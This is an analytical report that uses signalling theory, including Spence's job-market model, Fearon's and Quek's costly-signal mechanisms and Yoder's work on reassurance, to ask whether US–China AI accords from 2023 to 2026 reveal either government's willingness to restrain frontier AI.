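# Costly and cheap signals in US–China agreements on artificial intelligence

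## The agreements and what observers want to learn from them

Since November 2023 the governments of the United States and China have repeatedly announced that they agree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Their officials have met to discuss those risks, and their presidents have affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly. In 2026, around the time of three summits, the Trump and Xi governments announced a dialogue on AI, a channel for talking about AI incidents, and an understanding about humans in military decisions. Throughout this period the two countries have been each other's main rivals in building AI.

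People who follow these announcements often want to learn whether each government would accept limits on the most advanced AI if the other did, but neither government has put that information into them. If Beijing would accept limits, an American offer to slow down might bring a Chinese slowdown in return, and refusing to make the offer wastes that chance. If Beijing wouldn't, the same offer gives China time to catch up or pull ahead. Chinese officials face the same question about Washington.

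There is little direct evidence of either government's attitude to limits on AI, because the two have hardly begun to discuss them. Several specialists told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that they did not expect the autumn 2026 talks to include negotiations on comprehensive AI governance. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the prospects were limited because the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Observers therefore try to infer each government's attitude to limits from its agreements on other subjects.

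*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems in existence or in development at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. *Frontier restraint* means that a government limits or slows the development of frontier AI, or submits it to outside checks, in a way that somewhat weakens the government's own position. A cap on the computing power that a company may use to train a model would be an example if it were low enough to weaken that position.

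Limiting a rival's AI does not show that a government will limit its own. On 16 November 2026, three days before the year's most recent summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which holds back Chinese frontier AI but not American. A rule about how armed forces use AI doesn't show this either, since a government can obey it while its companies train ever more capable models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this distinction when he announced the understanding on military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

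### Four outcomes and two types

Imagine that each government makes one choice: hold back its frontier AI, or push on. Two governments with two choices each can produce four outcomes. Seen from one of the capitals, they are:

- *mutual restraint*, in which both hold back;
- *its own lead*, in which the rival holds back and it pushes on;
- *a race*, in which both push on;
- *the rival's lead*, in which it holds back and the rival pushes on.

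There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes, and two assumptions remove most of them. Assume that every government puts the rival's lead last. That leaves six orders. Assume also that every government would rather lead than race, since a race means the same effort with a competitor alongside. That leaves three:

- mutual restraint > own lead > race > rival's lead
- own lead > mutual restraint > race > rival's lead
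- own lead > race > mutual restraint > rival's lead

A government's *type* is its private preferences, which others cannot observe. The two types are *restraint-preferring* governments, which rank mutual restraint first, and *lead-seeking* governments, which rank their own lead first. Lead-seeking governments differ in whether they prefer mutual restraint to a race. Those that do would sign a limit that inspectors could enforce on both sides, because enforcement removes the option of leading and leaves only a choice between mutual restraint and a race. Those that prefer a race would refuse even an enforceable limit.

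Without enforcement, each government has to guess what the other will do. A lead-seeking government pushes on either way, to gain the lead if the rival holds back and to avoid falling behind if it doesn't. A restraint-preferring government holds back only if it expects the rival to do the same. Two restraint-preferring governments that distrust each other will therefore race just as two lead-seeking ones would, so outside observers can't tell from the race alone which kind of government they are watching.

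How much trust is enough? Take made-up values for a restraint-preferring government: 10 for mutual restraint, 8 for its own lead, 3 for a race and 0 for the rival's lead. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's holding back. Then:

- holding back is worth 10*p* on average;
- pushing on is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 + 5*p*.

Holding back is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 0.6. If a government valued its own lead at 9.5 instead of 8, the threshold would rise to about 0.86. So a government can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

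The threshold also gives a lead-seeking government its reason to look restraint-preferring. Say its rival is the restraint-preferring government with the values above, and currently puts *p* at 0.5. The rival pushes on, and the result is a race. If friendly announcements raise *p* to 0.7, the rival holds back, the lead-seeking government pushes on regardless, and it gets the outcome it ranks first. A restraint-preferring government would like to raise its rival's *p* too, for the honest purpose of reaching mutual restraint. Both types therefore want the rival to see them as restraint-preferring, which is why an observer can't simply take the announcements at face value. (What would let an observer tell the types apart is the business of signalling theory.)

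Leaders can also have domestic reasons to announce agreements. Trump announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR, linked the announcement to a run of technology outages in the United States and midterm elections in which voters of both parties had opposed the unchecked building of data centres. A president in that position could benefit politically from talking about guardrails, whatever he thinks about limiting frontier AI.

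There are quotations to support either reading of either government. Trump spoke of guardrails, but he has declared that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carried the state news agency's account of Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

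The model assumes that the worst outcome for a government is its rival taking the lead. A government that expected a race to end with nobody in control of the AI systems might instead rank the race last, and it would then hold back even if its rival pushed on. The labels would still apply, because they depend only on which outcome a government ranks first.

The other simplification is to treat a government as a single decision-maker. Members of Trump's cabinet have disagreed in public about China. KJZZ described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as in favour of selling American chips there and Bessent as more hawkish. Governments also change hands. Joe Biden was president for the accords of 2023 and 2024, and Trump for those of 2026, while Xi led China throughout. Anything an observer learned about Washington's type in 2024 was therefore about people who have since left office.

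### The accords, 2023 to 2026

This report uses "accord" loosely, to cover a meeting of officials, a co-sponsored resolution and a sentence a minister said on television, because observers have drawn inferences from all of them. The White House covered the earlier ones in a single paragraph published after Biden and Xi met in Lima, which mentioned the AI dialogue and the co-sponsored resolutions and then discussed nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the 2026 summits as Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with another meeting expected at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

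| Date | Accord | Form | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Woodside summit, California (Biden and Xi) | Separate readouts | Agreement to hold government talks on AI risk |
| March 2024 | US-led UN resolution | General Assembly resolution, China among the co-sponsors | Call for safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the service of development |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Closed meeting of officials, separate readouts | Exchange of views on AI risks and how each side manages them |
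| July 2024 | China-led UN resolution | General Assembly resolution, US among the co-sponsors | Call for help to developing countries in building AI capacity |
| November 2024 | Lima summit (Biden and Xi) | Separate readouts | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit (Trump and Xi) | Officials' statements on each side | Agreement to open a government dialogue on AI |
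| September 2026 | Washington summit (Trump and Xi) | US fact sheet, Chinese release | AI dialogue with a round by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit (Trump and Xi) | Separate accounts, with the AI items announced orally by US officials | Humans to stay involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" to follow |

Eighteen months separate Lima from Beijing, and the change of American president falls between them.

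### Readouts, resolutions and the law

A *readout* is a government's published summary of a meeting. The other side does not sign it and may not have seen it. A summit usually produces two, one from each government, and they are not always called readouts. After the Washington summit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published a release with eight numbered outcomes.

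In its readout of the Lima meeting, the White House wrote that the two presidents "affirmed the need" for humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Other sentences are about Biden alone, who "raised concerns" about Chinese trade policy and "condemned" North Korea's deployment of troops to Russia. Only the sentences about both leaders claim an agreement, and even those are one government's account of what the other agreed to. The claim is stronger if the other government publishes it too.

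The American and Chinese accounts of the Washington summit match on substance but differ on what to call the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American fact sheet lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, a meeting by November and a channel for incidents. The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes all three. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks accordingly. Beijing called them the China–US AI dialogue, and its foreign ministry, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

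The other two summits of 2026 left a thinner record. After the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covered the results at length but did not mention AI. Four days later, a ministry spokesman answering a question at a press briefing said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. This confirmed what Bessent had already told the press, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The record from Shenzhen is thinner still. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a television interview, and VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to stay under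 human control at the meeting, but that is his own position and is not evidence of what Trump accepted.

None of these texts legally binds either government. A text can be binding without the title "treaty", because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its name. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, looks at a text's wording and circumstances to decide whether the states meant to bind themselves. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case of 1978, Greece argued that a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers committed both countries to let the court hear a dispute over the seabed. The judges accepted that a communiqué could create such a commitment but found that this one did not.

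A pair of readouts is less likely than that communiqué to count as a binding agreement, since the two sides share no common text. A state can also bind itself by a public declaration, as the court found in 1974 after France announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But in 2006 the court added that the declaration must be clear and specific, and "affirmed the need" does not seem to oblige anyone to do anything specific.

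Both governments have used firmer instruments with each other. The Lima readout mentions meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in 1998. Alongside the eight outcomes of the Washington summit, the Chinese release recorded that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such memoranda are often not legally binding either, but they give both sides a shared text. The release mentions no such document for the AI channel.

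The two UN resolutions are common texts, and they fall short of law for a different reason. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, to discuss and recommend. The Assembly can decide the organisation's internal affairs, such as its budget. On other matters, the Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions but not the Assembly's. Co-sponsoring a draft, which means putting a state's name to it as a backer, does not make the resolution binding.

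Assembly resolutions can still help form customary law, as the International Court of Justice acknowledged in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. But custom also requires states to follow the rule in practice because they believe the law demands it, and that takes much more than two resolutions from a single year. Currently, if either government acted against one of the accords, the other could protest or leave the talks, but it would have no legal claim.

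## What makes a signal informative

Neither government could take the other to court over one of these accords, so an observer needs some other reason to give them weight. One approach is to ask which kinds of government would have made them. An accord is good evidence that a government prefers restraint if only a government with that preference would have made it, but it is no evidence if a government seeking the lead would have made it just as readily. Economists and political scientists call this reasoning signalling theory, and its founding example is about job applicants.

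### Education as a signal

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and asking doesn't help, because every applicant will claim to be productive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket and asked whether an employer could learn something from an applicant's education even if it didn't make the applicant better at the job.

His example has two groups of workers. Weaker workers produce 1 unit of value for the employer, and stronger workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a weaker worker *y* but a stronger worker only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, *y*\*, and 1 to everybody else. Education short of the threshold earns nothing, and neither does education beyond it, so each worker chooses between none and exactly *y*\*:

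- a weaker worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so he goes without if *y*\* is more than 1;
- a stronger worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so he studies if *y*\* is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a weaker worker would net only 0.5 by studying and so takes the wage of 1, while a stronger worker nets 1.25 by studying. The employer's belief that educated workers are better turns out to be correct. Economists call this *separating*, meaning that different types behave differently, so observers can infer the type from the behaviour. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 would cost the stronger workers more without improving the sorting.

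The same workers can also *pool*, meaning that all types behave alike. Suppose half of them are weak, and the employer assumes anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is weak. Anyone with 0.4 or more could be either type, so he pays them the average, 1.5. After subtracting the cost of studying, a weaker worker is left with 1.1 and a stronger one with 1.3. Both amounts are more than the wage of 1 they would get without studying, so everybody studies and the employer learns nothing from the qualification. To an outside observer, it would still look like a real hurdle, since it costs something and anyone who skips it earns less.

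The signal works only if education costs the stronger workers less. If it cost both groups *y*, no threshold the employer set could separate them. Even with a difference in cost, the signal fails if no suitable amount of education is available. Spence considered a case where education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units cost a stronger worker 1.5, which is more than the extra wage, and one unit costs too little to deter the weaker workers. Governments can face a similar problem when their only options are statements that any government would sign and concessions that none would make.

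An employer hires many people, eventually sees how good they are, and corrects his beliefs about what education indicates. A foreign ministry watching a single rival may wait decades to learn what the rival wanted, and may never learn it. The ministry therefore has fewer chances to correct its estimates of how each type of rival would behave, and those estimates are much rougher than an employer's.

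Spence also distinguished signals from *indices*, terms he took from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who had used them in a 1970 book on international relations. Both are observable, but the sender can change a signal, such as education, and can't change an index, such as age or a past criminal record. What a government did five years ago is therefore an index, while the wording of its next communiqué is a signal. Something the sender could change can also work as an index if changing it is too expensive. Spence noted that people could buy a house to impress a lender, but nobody does because the house costs far more than the loan is worth to them, so the lender can treat home ownership as an index.

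### The separating condition

Spence's inequalities carry over to governments. Let *B* be what a government gains if others believe that it prefers restraint. A restraint-preferring government will perform an act to show this if the act costs it no more than *B*. A lead-seeking government will decline to imitate it if the act costs more than *B*. So an act separates the two types when:

cost to the restraint-preferring type ≤ *B* < cost to the lead-seeking type

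In the job market, *B* is the extra wage of 1, and the condition is that *y*\*/2 is at most 1 and *y*\* is more than 1.

For an example with governments, take made-up values again. A restraint-preferring government values mutual restraint at 10 and a race at 3. A lead-seeking government values its own lead at 10 and a race at 3. Suppose that the rival holds back if it believes that it faces a restraint-preferring government, and otherwise pushes on. Being believed then turns a race into mutual restraint for the restraint-preferring government, and a race into its own lead for the lead-seeking one. *B* is 7 in both cases. Here is what happens with acts of various costs:

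| Cost to the restraint-preferring type | Cost to the lead-seeking type | Who performs the act | What an observer learns from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Both | Nothing |
| 6 | 6 | Both | Nothing |
| 2 | 5 | Both | Nothing |
| 0 | 9 | Restraint-preferring only | The type |
| 4 | 9 | Restraint-preferring only | The type |
| 9 | 9 | Neither | Nothing |

The top row is *cheap talk*, a statement that costs its sender nothing to make and nothing directly to break. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) recounts Crawford and Sobel's result that cheap talk can still inform, and can do so more precisely when the two sides' interests are closer. The act that costs an honest government nothing deserves more trust than the act that costs both types 6. An act's cost separates the two types only if it is below *B* for an honest government and above *B* for the other type. An act that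 costs them 2 and 5 respectively doesn't separate them, because both still find it worth doing.

The condition also assumes that both types gain equally from being believed. If one gains more, it may accept a cost that the other won't, so an equally expensive act can sometimes separate them. For example, suppose two states each want to scare a rival away from a piece of territory. The state that wants the territory more gains more from scaring the rival off, so it will burn more money to do so. This works for threats because the state that gains more from being believed is also the one whose threat is genuine.

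It's much less clear that costly signaling works for frontier restraint, where a government seeking a lead also gains from a trusting rival. If that government valued its lead at 15 instead of 10, it would gain 12 from being believed, so it would perform the act even at a cost of 9.

### From behaviour to probabilities

Real governments are less predictable than this. A president who prefers restraint may refuse a good agreement to please his party, and one who seeks a lead may accept a bad bargain by mistake. A more realistic model therefore gives each type some probability of performing an act and uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

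In an illustrative example, 300 of 1,000 governments prefer restraint and 700 seek a lead, so an observer who knows nothing else about a government gives it a 30% chance of preferring restraint. All 1,000 are offered a pledge that requires almost nothing of them, and 95% of the restraint-preferring governments (285) and 90% of the lead-seeking governments (630) sign. Of the 915 signatories, 31% prefer restraint, so a signature raises the observer's estimate by one percentage point.

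Suppose an act costs lead-seeking governments much more than restraint-preferring ones, so that 180 of 300 restraint-preferring governments (60%) perform it, but only 35 of 700 lead-seeking ones (5%) do. An observer who sees a government perform this act should put the probability that it prefers restraint at 180 out of 215, or 84%.

| What the observer sees | Restraint-preferring governments (of 300) | Lead-seeking governments (of 700) | Probability that it prefers restraint |
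| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It signs the pledge | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| It refuses the pledge | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| It performs the act | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| It doesn't perform the act | 120 | 665 | 15% |

Refusing the pledge shifts the observer's estimate by 12 points, while signing shifts it by only one, because nearly every government signs and the few that refuse are disproportionately lead-seeking. A government that understood this might sign to avoid being among the refusers, much as workers in Spence's pooling equilibrium study to avoid the low wage. Governments can therefore have a reason to sign a pledge even though signing barely helps an observer distinguish between them.

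The update depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. For the pledge the ratio is 95 to 90, and for the act it is 12 to 1. If an act required such a sacrifice that only 10% of each type performed it, the ratio would be 1, and an observer who saw a government perform it should keep the estimate at 30%.

Observers who start with different beliefs will still differ after seeing the same act. An observer who started at 10% would reach 57% after seeing the 12-to-1 act, compared with 84% for the observer who started at 30%.

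Eight pledges, each with the same ratio of 95 to 90, would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 40% if each were independent evidence. They usually aren't, because a lead-seeking government that signs the first pledge to look cooperative will probably sign the next seven for the same reason. The eighth signature then adds almost nothing to the first.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

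Spence's workers bear the cost of their education up front. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, pointed out that political leaders can also arrange to bear costs later. Leaders *sink costs* when they spend something now that they won't get back, and his example is mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they make a commitment that would be costly to break, for instance because voters would punish them. Political scientists call that punishment an *audience cost*.

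The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to explain how the United States could convince others that it would fight for distant allies. According to Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, the methods Schelling and others described included signing binding alliance treaties and stationing small forces abroad. A small force can't stop an invasion, but an American president would find it very hard to stay out of a war in which American soldiers had already died.

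In Fearon's game-theoretic model of each method, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a costly signal and then back down when a rival challenges them. A resolved leader who loses nothing by signalling will send the strongest signal available. A bluffer must then match it and risk the full penalty, because a weaker signal would reveal the bluff. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. Fearon called it puzzling that this logic doesn't always prevent bluffing in the real world.

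Tying hands can also change what a government does, regardless of what it reveals about the government's preferences. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a frequent confusion between commitment and signalling. For example, a government that wants the lead might sign an enforceable limit because it prefers mutual restraint to a race. Its rival would then get the restraint it wanted without learning whether the government ranked mutual restraint first.

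Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's two methods are half of a larger set. Fearon's sunk costs come early, and the sender bears them whatever it does afterwards. The costs of tied hands come late, and only if the sender breaks its word. Since timing and conditionality can vary separately, there are four combinations:

| | The sender pays regardless | What the sender pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
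| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost comes now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Cost comes later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

A state might build a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it would defend the ally. Once the base is built, the money spent on construction is a sunk cost. *Installment costs* are the fixed costs that follow, such as guarding the base and paying specialists to look after the weapons. Quek put these at very roughly $260 million a year for an American base in a NATO country. Some costs are not financial, such as the risk of an accident. If the state has only announced the base, construction is also an installment cost, because the state hasn't paid for anything yet.

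*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender incurs now and can offset later by following through. Quek's example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing is a nuisance, but it is part of the work of leaving, so it makes the threat easier to carry out. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantánamo. The evacuation did little to help the United States win a war, but it made a war less costly to fight. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. The same reports described a higher alert for American forces and a journalist's leak that an intervention in Cuba was imminent, so nobody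 can say how much the hospital order influenced him.

Real signals usually combine several of the four kinds of cost. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba carried installment costs because he expected to maintain it for months, and audience costs because he announced it on television. Jervis was puzzled that states often signal with acts that seem too cheap to convince anyone, and Quek thinks the puzzle may come from overlooking these combinations.

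The four mechanisms can satisfy the separating condition in different ways. With tied hands, a government incurs a penalty only if it breaks its word, so the difference between the types comes from what they do after making the promise. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. Suppose that breaking a promise carries a penalty of 20 and there is a one-in-four chance that anyone notices. A lead-seeking government then expects to lose 5, less than the 7 it gains from being believed, so it makes the promise. The promise separates the types only if the chance of exposure exceeds 35%.

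Reducible costs work like a tenant's deposit, which is returned only if the tenant takes care of the property, so how much the sender loses depends on its conduct. With a pure sunk cost, honest and dishonest senders lose the same amount, so the signal distinguishes them only if the honest sender has more to gain.

If the sender can stop paying, installment costs can even be lower for a dishonest government than for an honest one. A government that plans to break its word pays for a year or two and stops, while an honest one goes on paying. Quek makes the related point that if there is a serious risk that the sender will stop, installment costs need support from something like tied hands, which makes stopping costly.

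### How people respond to the four mechanisms

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory, and that X had sent a signal threatening war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and to one of three costs on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"). In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had paid 0, 2 or 10 and could not recover it. In the reducible-cost version, X had paid 0, 2 or 10 and would get the same amount back if it carried out the threat. Participants then judged how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were:

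| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost, but a low cost didn't. The low-cost scores were slightly lower than the costless ones, though the difference could be due to chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest a lack of resolve. For installment costs, the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), which Quek interprets as a sign that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at every step up in cost.

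In the costless column, the threat should be the same in all four rows, yet its average score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is much larger than the effect of a high cost in the tied-hands experiment (0.46 points). Participants apparently reacted to the wording of each version as well as to the cost, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The participants were members of the public who read a short vignette about unnamed countries, although Quek cites earlier work in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. The signal was also a threat, so no participant had to decide whether to believe a promise to hold back.

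The experiments also measure only whether people *believe* costly signals, not whether the signals separate honest senders from dishonest ones. In a 2016 study, Quek ran games with real stakes and set a sunk cost that, in theory, only resolved players would pay. Players with high resolve did pay it more often, but opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. So people can ignore an informative signal, and presumably they can also be persuaded by an uninformative one.

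### Signals of resolve and signals of reassurance

Most classic examples in this literature are signals of *resolve*, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. An observer of the AI accords is looking for signals of *reassurance*, in which a state tries to show that its intentions are benign. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than signaling resolve.

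Models of reassurance often distinguish a state that prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner (the restraint-preferring type) from one that prefers exploitation (the lead-seeking type). Yoder starts from the premise that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. Such signals are easy to find in disputes over resolve. A leader who really will fight can publicly stake his reputation on it because he doesn't expect to back down. Even his spending on weapons is partly useful to him, since he would need them in the war he is threatening.

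The usual signals of reassurance cost honest states a good deal. Yoder goes through the ones that scholars have proposed:

- A state that cuts its forces, or passes up an easy expansion, becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including countries that have nothing to do with the quarrel.
- An arms control agreement is only a convincing signal if it favours the other side, because an agreement that gave the sender an advantage would attract aggressive states too.
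- Buying only defensive weapons is expensive where offensive ones are more efficient. Where defence is the efficient choice, many aggressive states would choose it as well.
- Paying for international institutions is tempting to leave to somebody richer, even for a state that wants the institutions to survive.

So benign states hesitate, and settle for weak signals that a hostile state can copy. Under the separating condition, the cost to the honest type often exceeds *B*, so it does not send the signal that would separate the types. Yoder infers this from the mechanisms in the literature rather than from a count of actual signals, and he accepts that how often states sink costs or tie their hands is an empirical question.

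Promising cooperation in public may not tie a leader's hands, because a hawkish audience won't punish him for abandoning a concession to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were weaker than those for threats, or absent. Foreign allies might punish him instead, but only if they wanted the cooperation to continue and could credibly threaten to leave.

He also argues that a rising power's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. A weaker state has to cooperate with a stronger one whatever its intentions, and an aggressive state that expects to grow has a strong incentive to seem friendly until it has grown. On this reasoning, Chinese cooperation on AI while American companies are ahead would tell Washington little about what Beijing would do if it caught up. A rising state's threats are better evidence, because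 a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger.

It can also be hard to tell which issue a cooperative act is about. A state that is bargaining gains from being honest about what it cares about most. During the Cold War, for example, the United States made its commitment to Berlin more believable by signaling that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia. But a state with bad intentions that is trying to reassure others gains from hiding what it cares about most. It will cooperate on issues that matter little to it and explain away its uncooperative acts as being about something minor, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. An observer therefore needs to know that a cooperative act concerned the issue they are worried about, or at least that a hostile government could not have cooperated there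 without harming its aims elsewhere.

Reassurance is still possible. Yoder mentions formal models in which signals remain partly credible even when power is shifting, sometimes because the declining state arranges a test. For example, it might withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there.

### When no costly signal appears

In the example of the 1,000 governments, failing to perform the 12-to-1 act cut the probability of a preference for restraint from 30% to 15%, because 60% of the restraint-preferring governments would have performed it. Now suppose the act is as costly for honest governments as the acts in Yoder's examples tend to be, and that only 10% of restraint-preferring governments and 1% of lead-seeking ones would perform it. Performing it would still be strong evidence of a preference for restraint, raising the probability from 30% to 81%, but not performing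 it would lower the probability only to 28%.

A government's silence is strong evidence against a preference for restraint only when the observer can name an act that a government with that preference would probably have performed. The observer has to consider the act's drawbacks for such a government, including the risk that its rival would take advantage. The observer also has to check that the government had the opportunity to act, because a government hasn't refused a limit if nobody has asked it to accept one.

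A half-hearted threat implies bad faith because a resolved leader loses nothing by making the strongest threat available. This rule applies less neatly to gestures of restraint. A government that sincerely prefers restraint may lose a lot by making the strongest gesture, and so might reasonably make a small one. An observer should expect a small gesture from both a cautious honest government and a dishonest one, so seeing one should change his view of the government's sincerity very little.

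A false belief about an act can also last a long time if nobody performs the act. Spence found an outcome in which no worker gets an education and the employer keeps believing that any educated worker would be one of the better ones, because he never meets one who could prove him wrong. Officials in Washington or Beijing could likewise be sure that the other government would never accept a limit on its own AI, and they would see no evidence to the contrary as long as neither government made the other a serious offer.

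## Agreements to hold talks

Most US–China accords on AI include an agreement to hold talks. Talks give each government a chance to make offers and learn what the other would accept. The agreement only commits a government to sending a delegation, which can attend without accepting anything. How much an observer can learn from such an agreement about frontier restraint depends on what kind of government would refuse it.

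### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi endorsed government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, but neither government promised to limit anything. According to the White House readout, the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout listed government talks on AI, alongside counternarcotics and military communication, among the areas where the presidents had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation. It did not state a purpose for the AI talks.

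The two delegations met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a team that included officials from the science ministry and the state planning agency. AI was one part of Yang's job of managing relations with Washington.

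Each side published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology-protection policies, one of China's main grievances. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

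No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a report on the 2026 talks, noted that little further cooperation on AI had followed the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. A government that badly wanted limits might have pressed for another meeting, but Biden abandoned his re-election campaign in July 2024, and Chinese officials who wanted a lasting agreement had good reason to wait to see who would succeed him.

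### Why either type would accept

A lead-seeking government has plenty of reasons to attend a meeting like the one in Geneva, since it would like to know how advanced its rival's models are and how worried the rival's officials seem. A restraint-preferring government wants the same information, because it has to estimate how likely its rival is to hold back.

Neither government has to answer the other's questions in talks, so both may learn very little. On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, American and Chinese officials held their first arms control talks in nearly five years. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) quotes a senior American official who said the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". US officials still thought the meeting was worthwhile simply because it had happened.

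Both types of government also care about appearances. An AI accident could harm countries that had no part in causing it, and a government that refused even to discuss the risk would look careless to them. Both types can also use talks to complain, which is much of what the two delegations did in Geneva. A lead-seeking government may also gain time, because its companies can keep training models between rounds while officials in the other capital argue against drastic steps that might upset the dialogue.

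Talks take up senior officials' time, a careless delegate can give away more than he learns, and hawks at home may accuse the president of going soft. There's no obvious reason why these costs would be higher for a lead-seeking government. Such a government probably does risk more if the rival uses the meeting to propose an actual limit, because rejecting a concrete proposal reveals more than never having received one. But it can avoid most of that risk by settling the agenda in advance. An agreement to talk therefore falls well short of the separating condition, which requires an act that a lead-seeking government would find too costly to imitate.

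### Talks as leverage

Governments sometimes withhold talks, which seems odd if agreeing to them is a cheap signal. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had put off further arms control consultations with the United States, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while the two sides had other disputes. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate change and counternarcotics.

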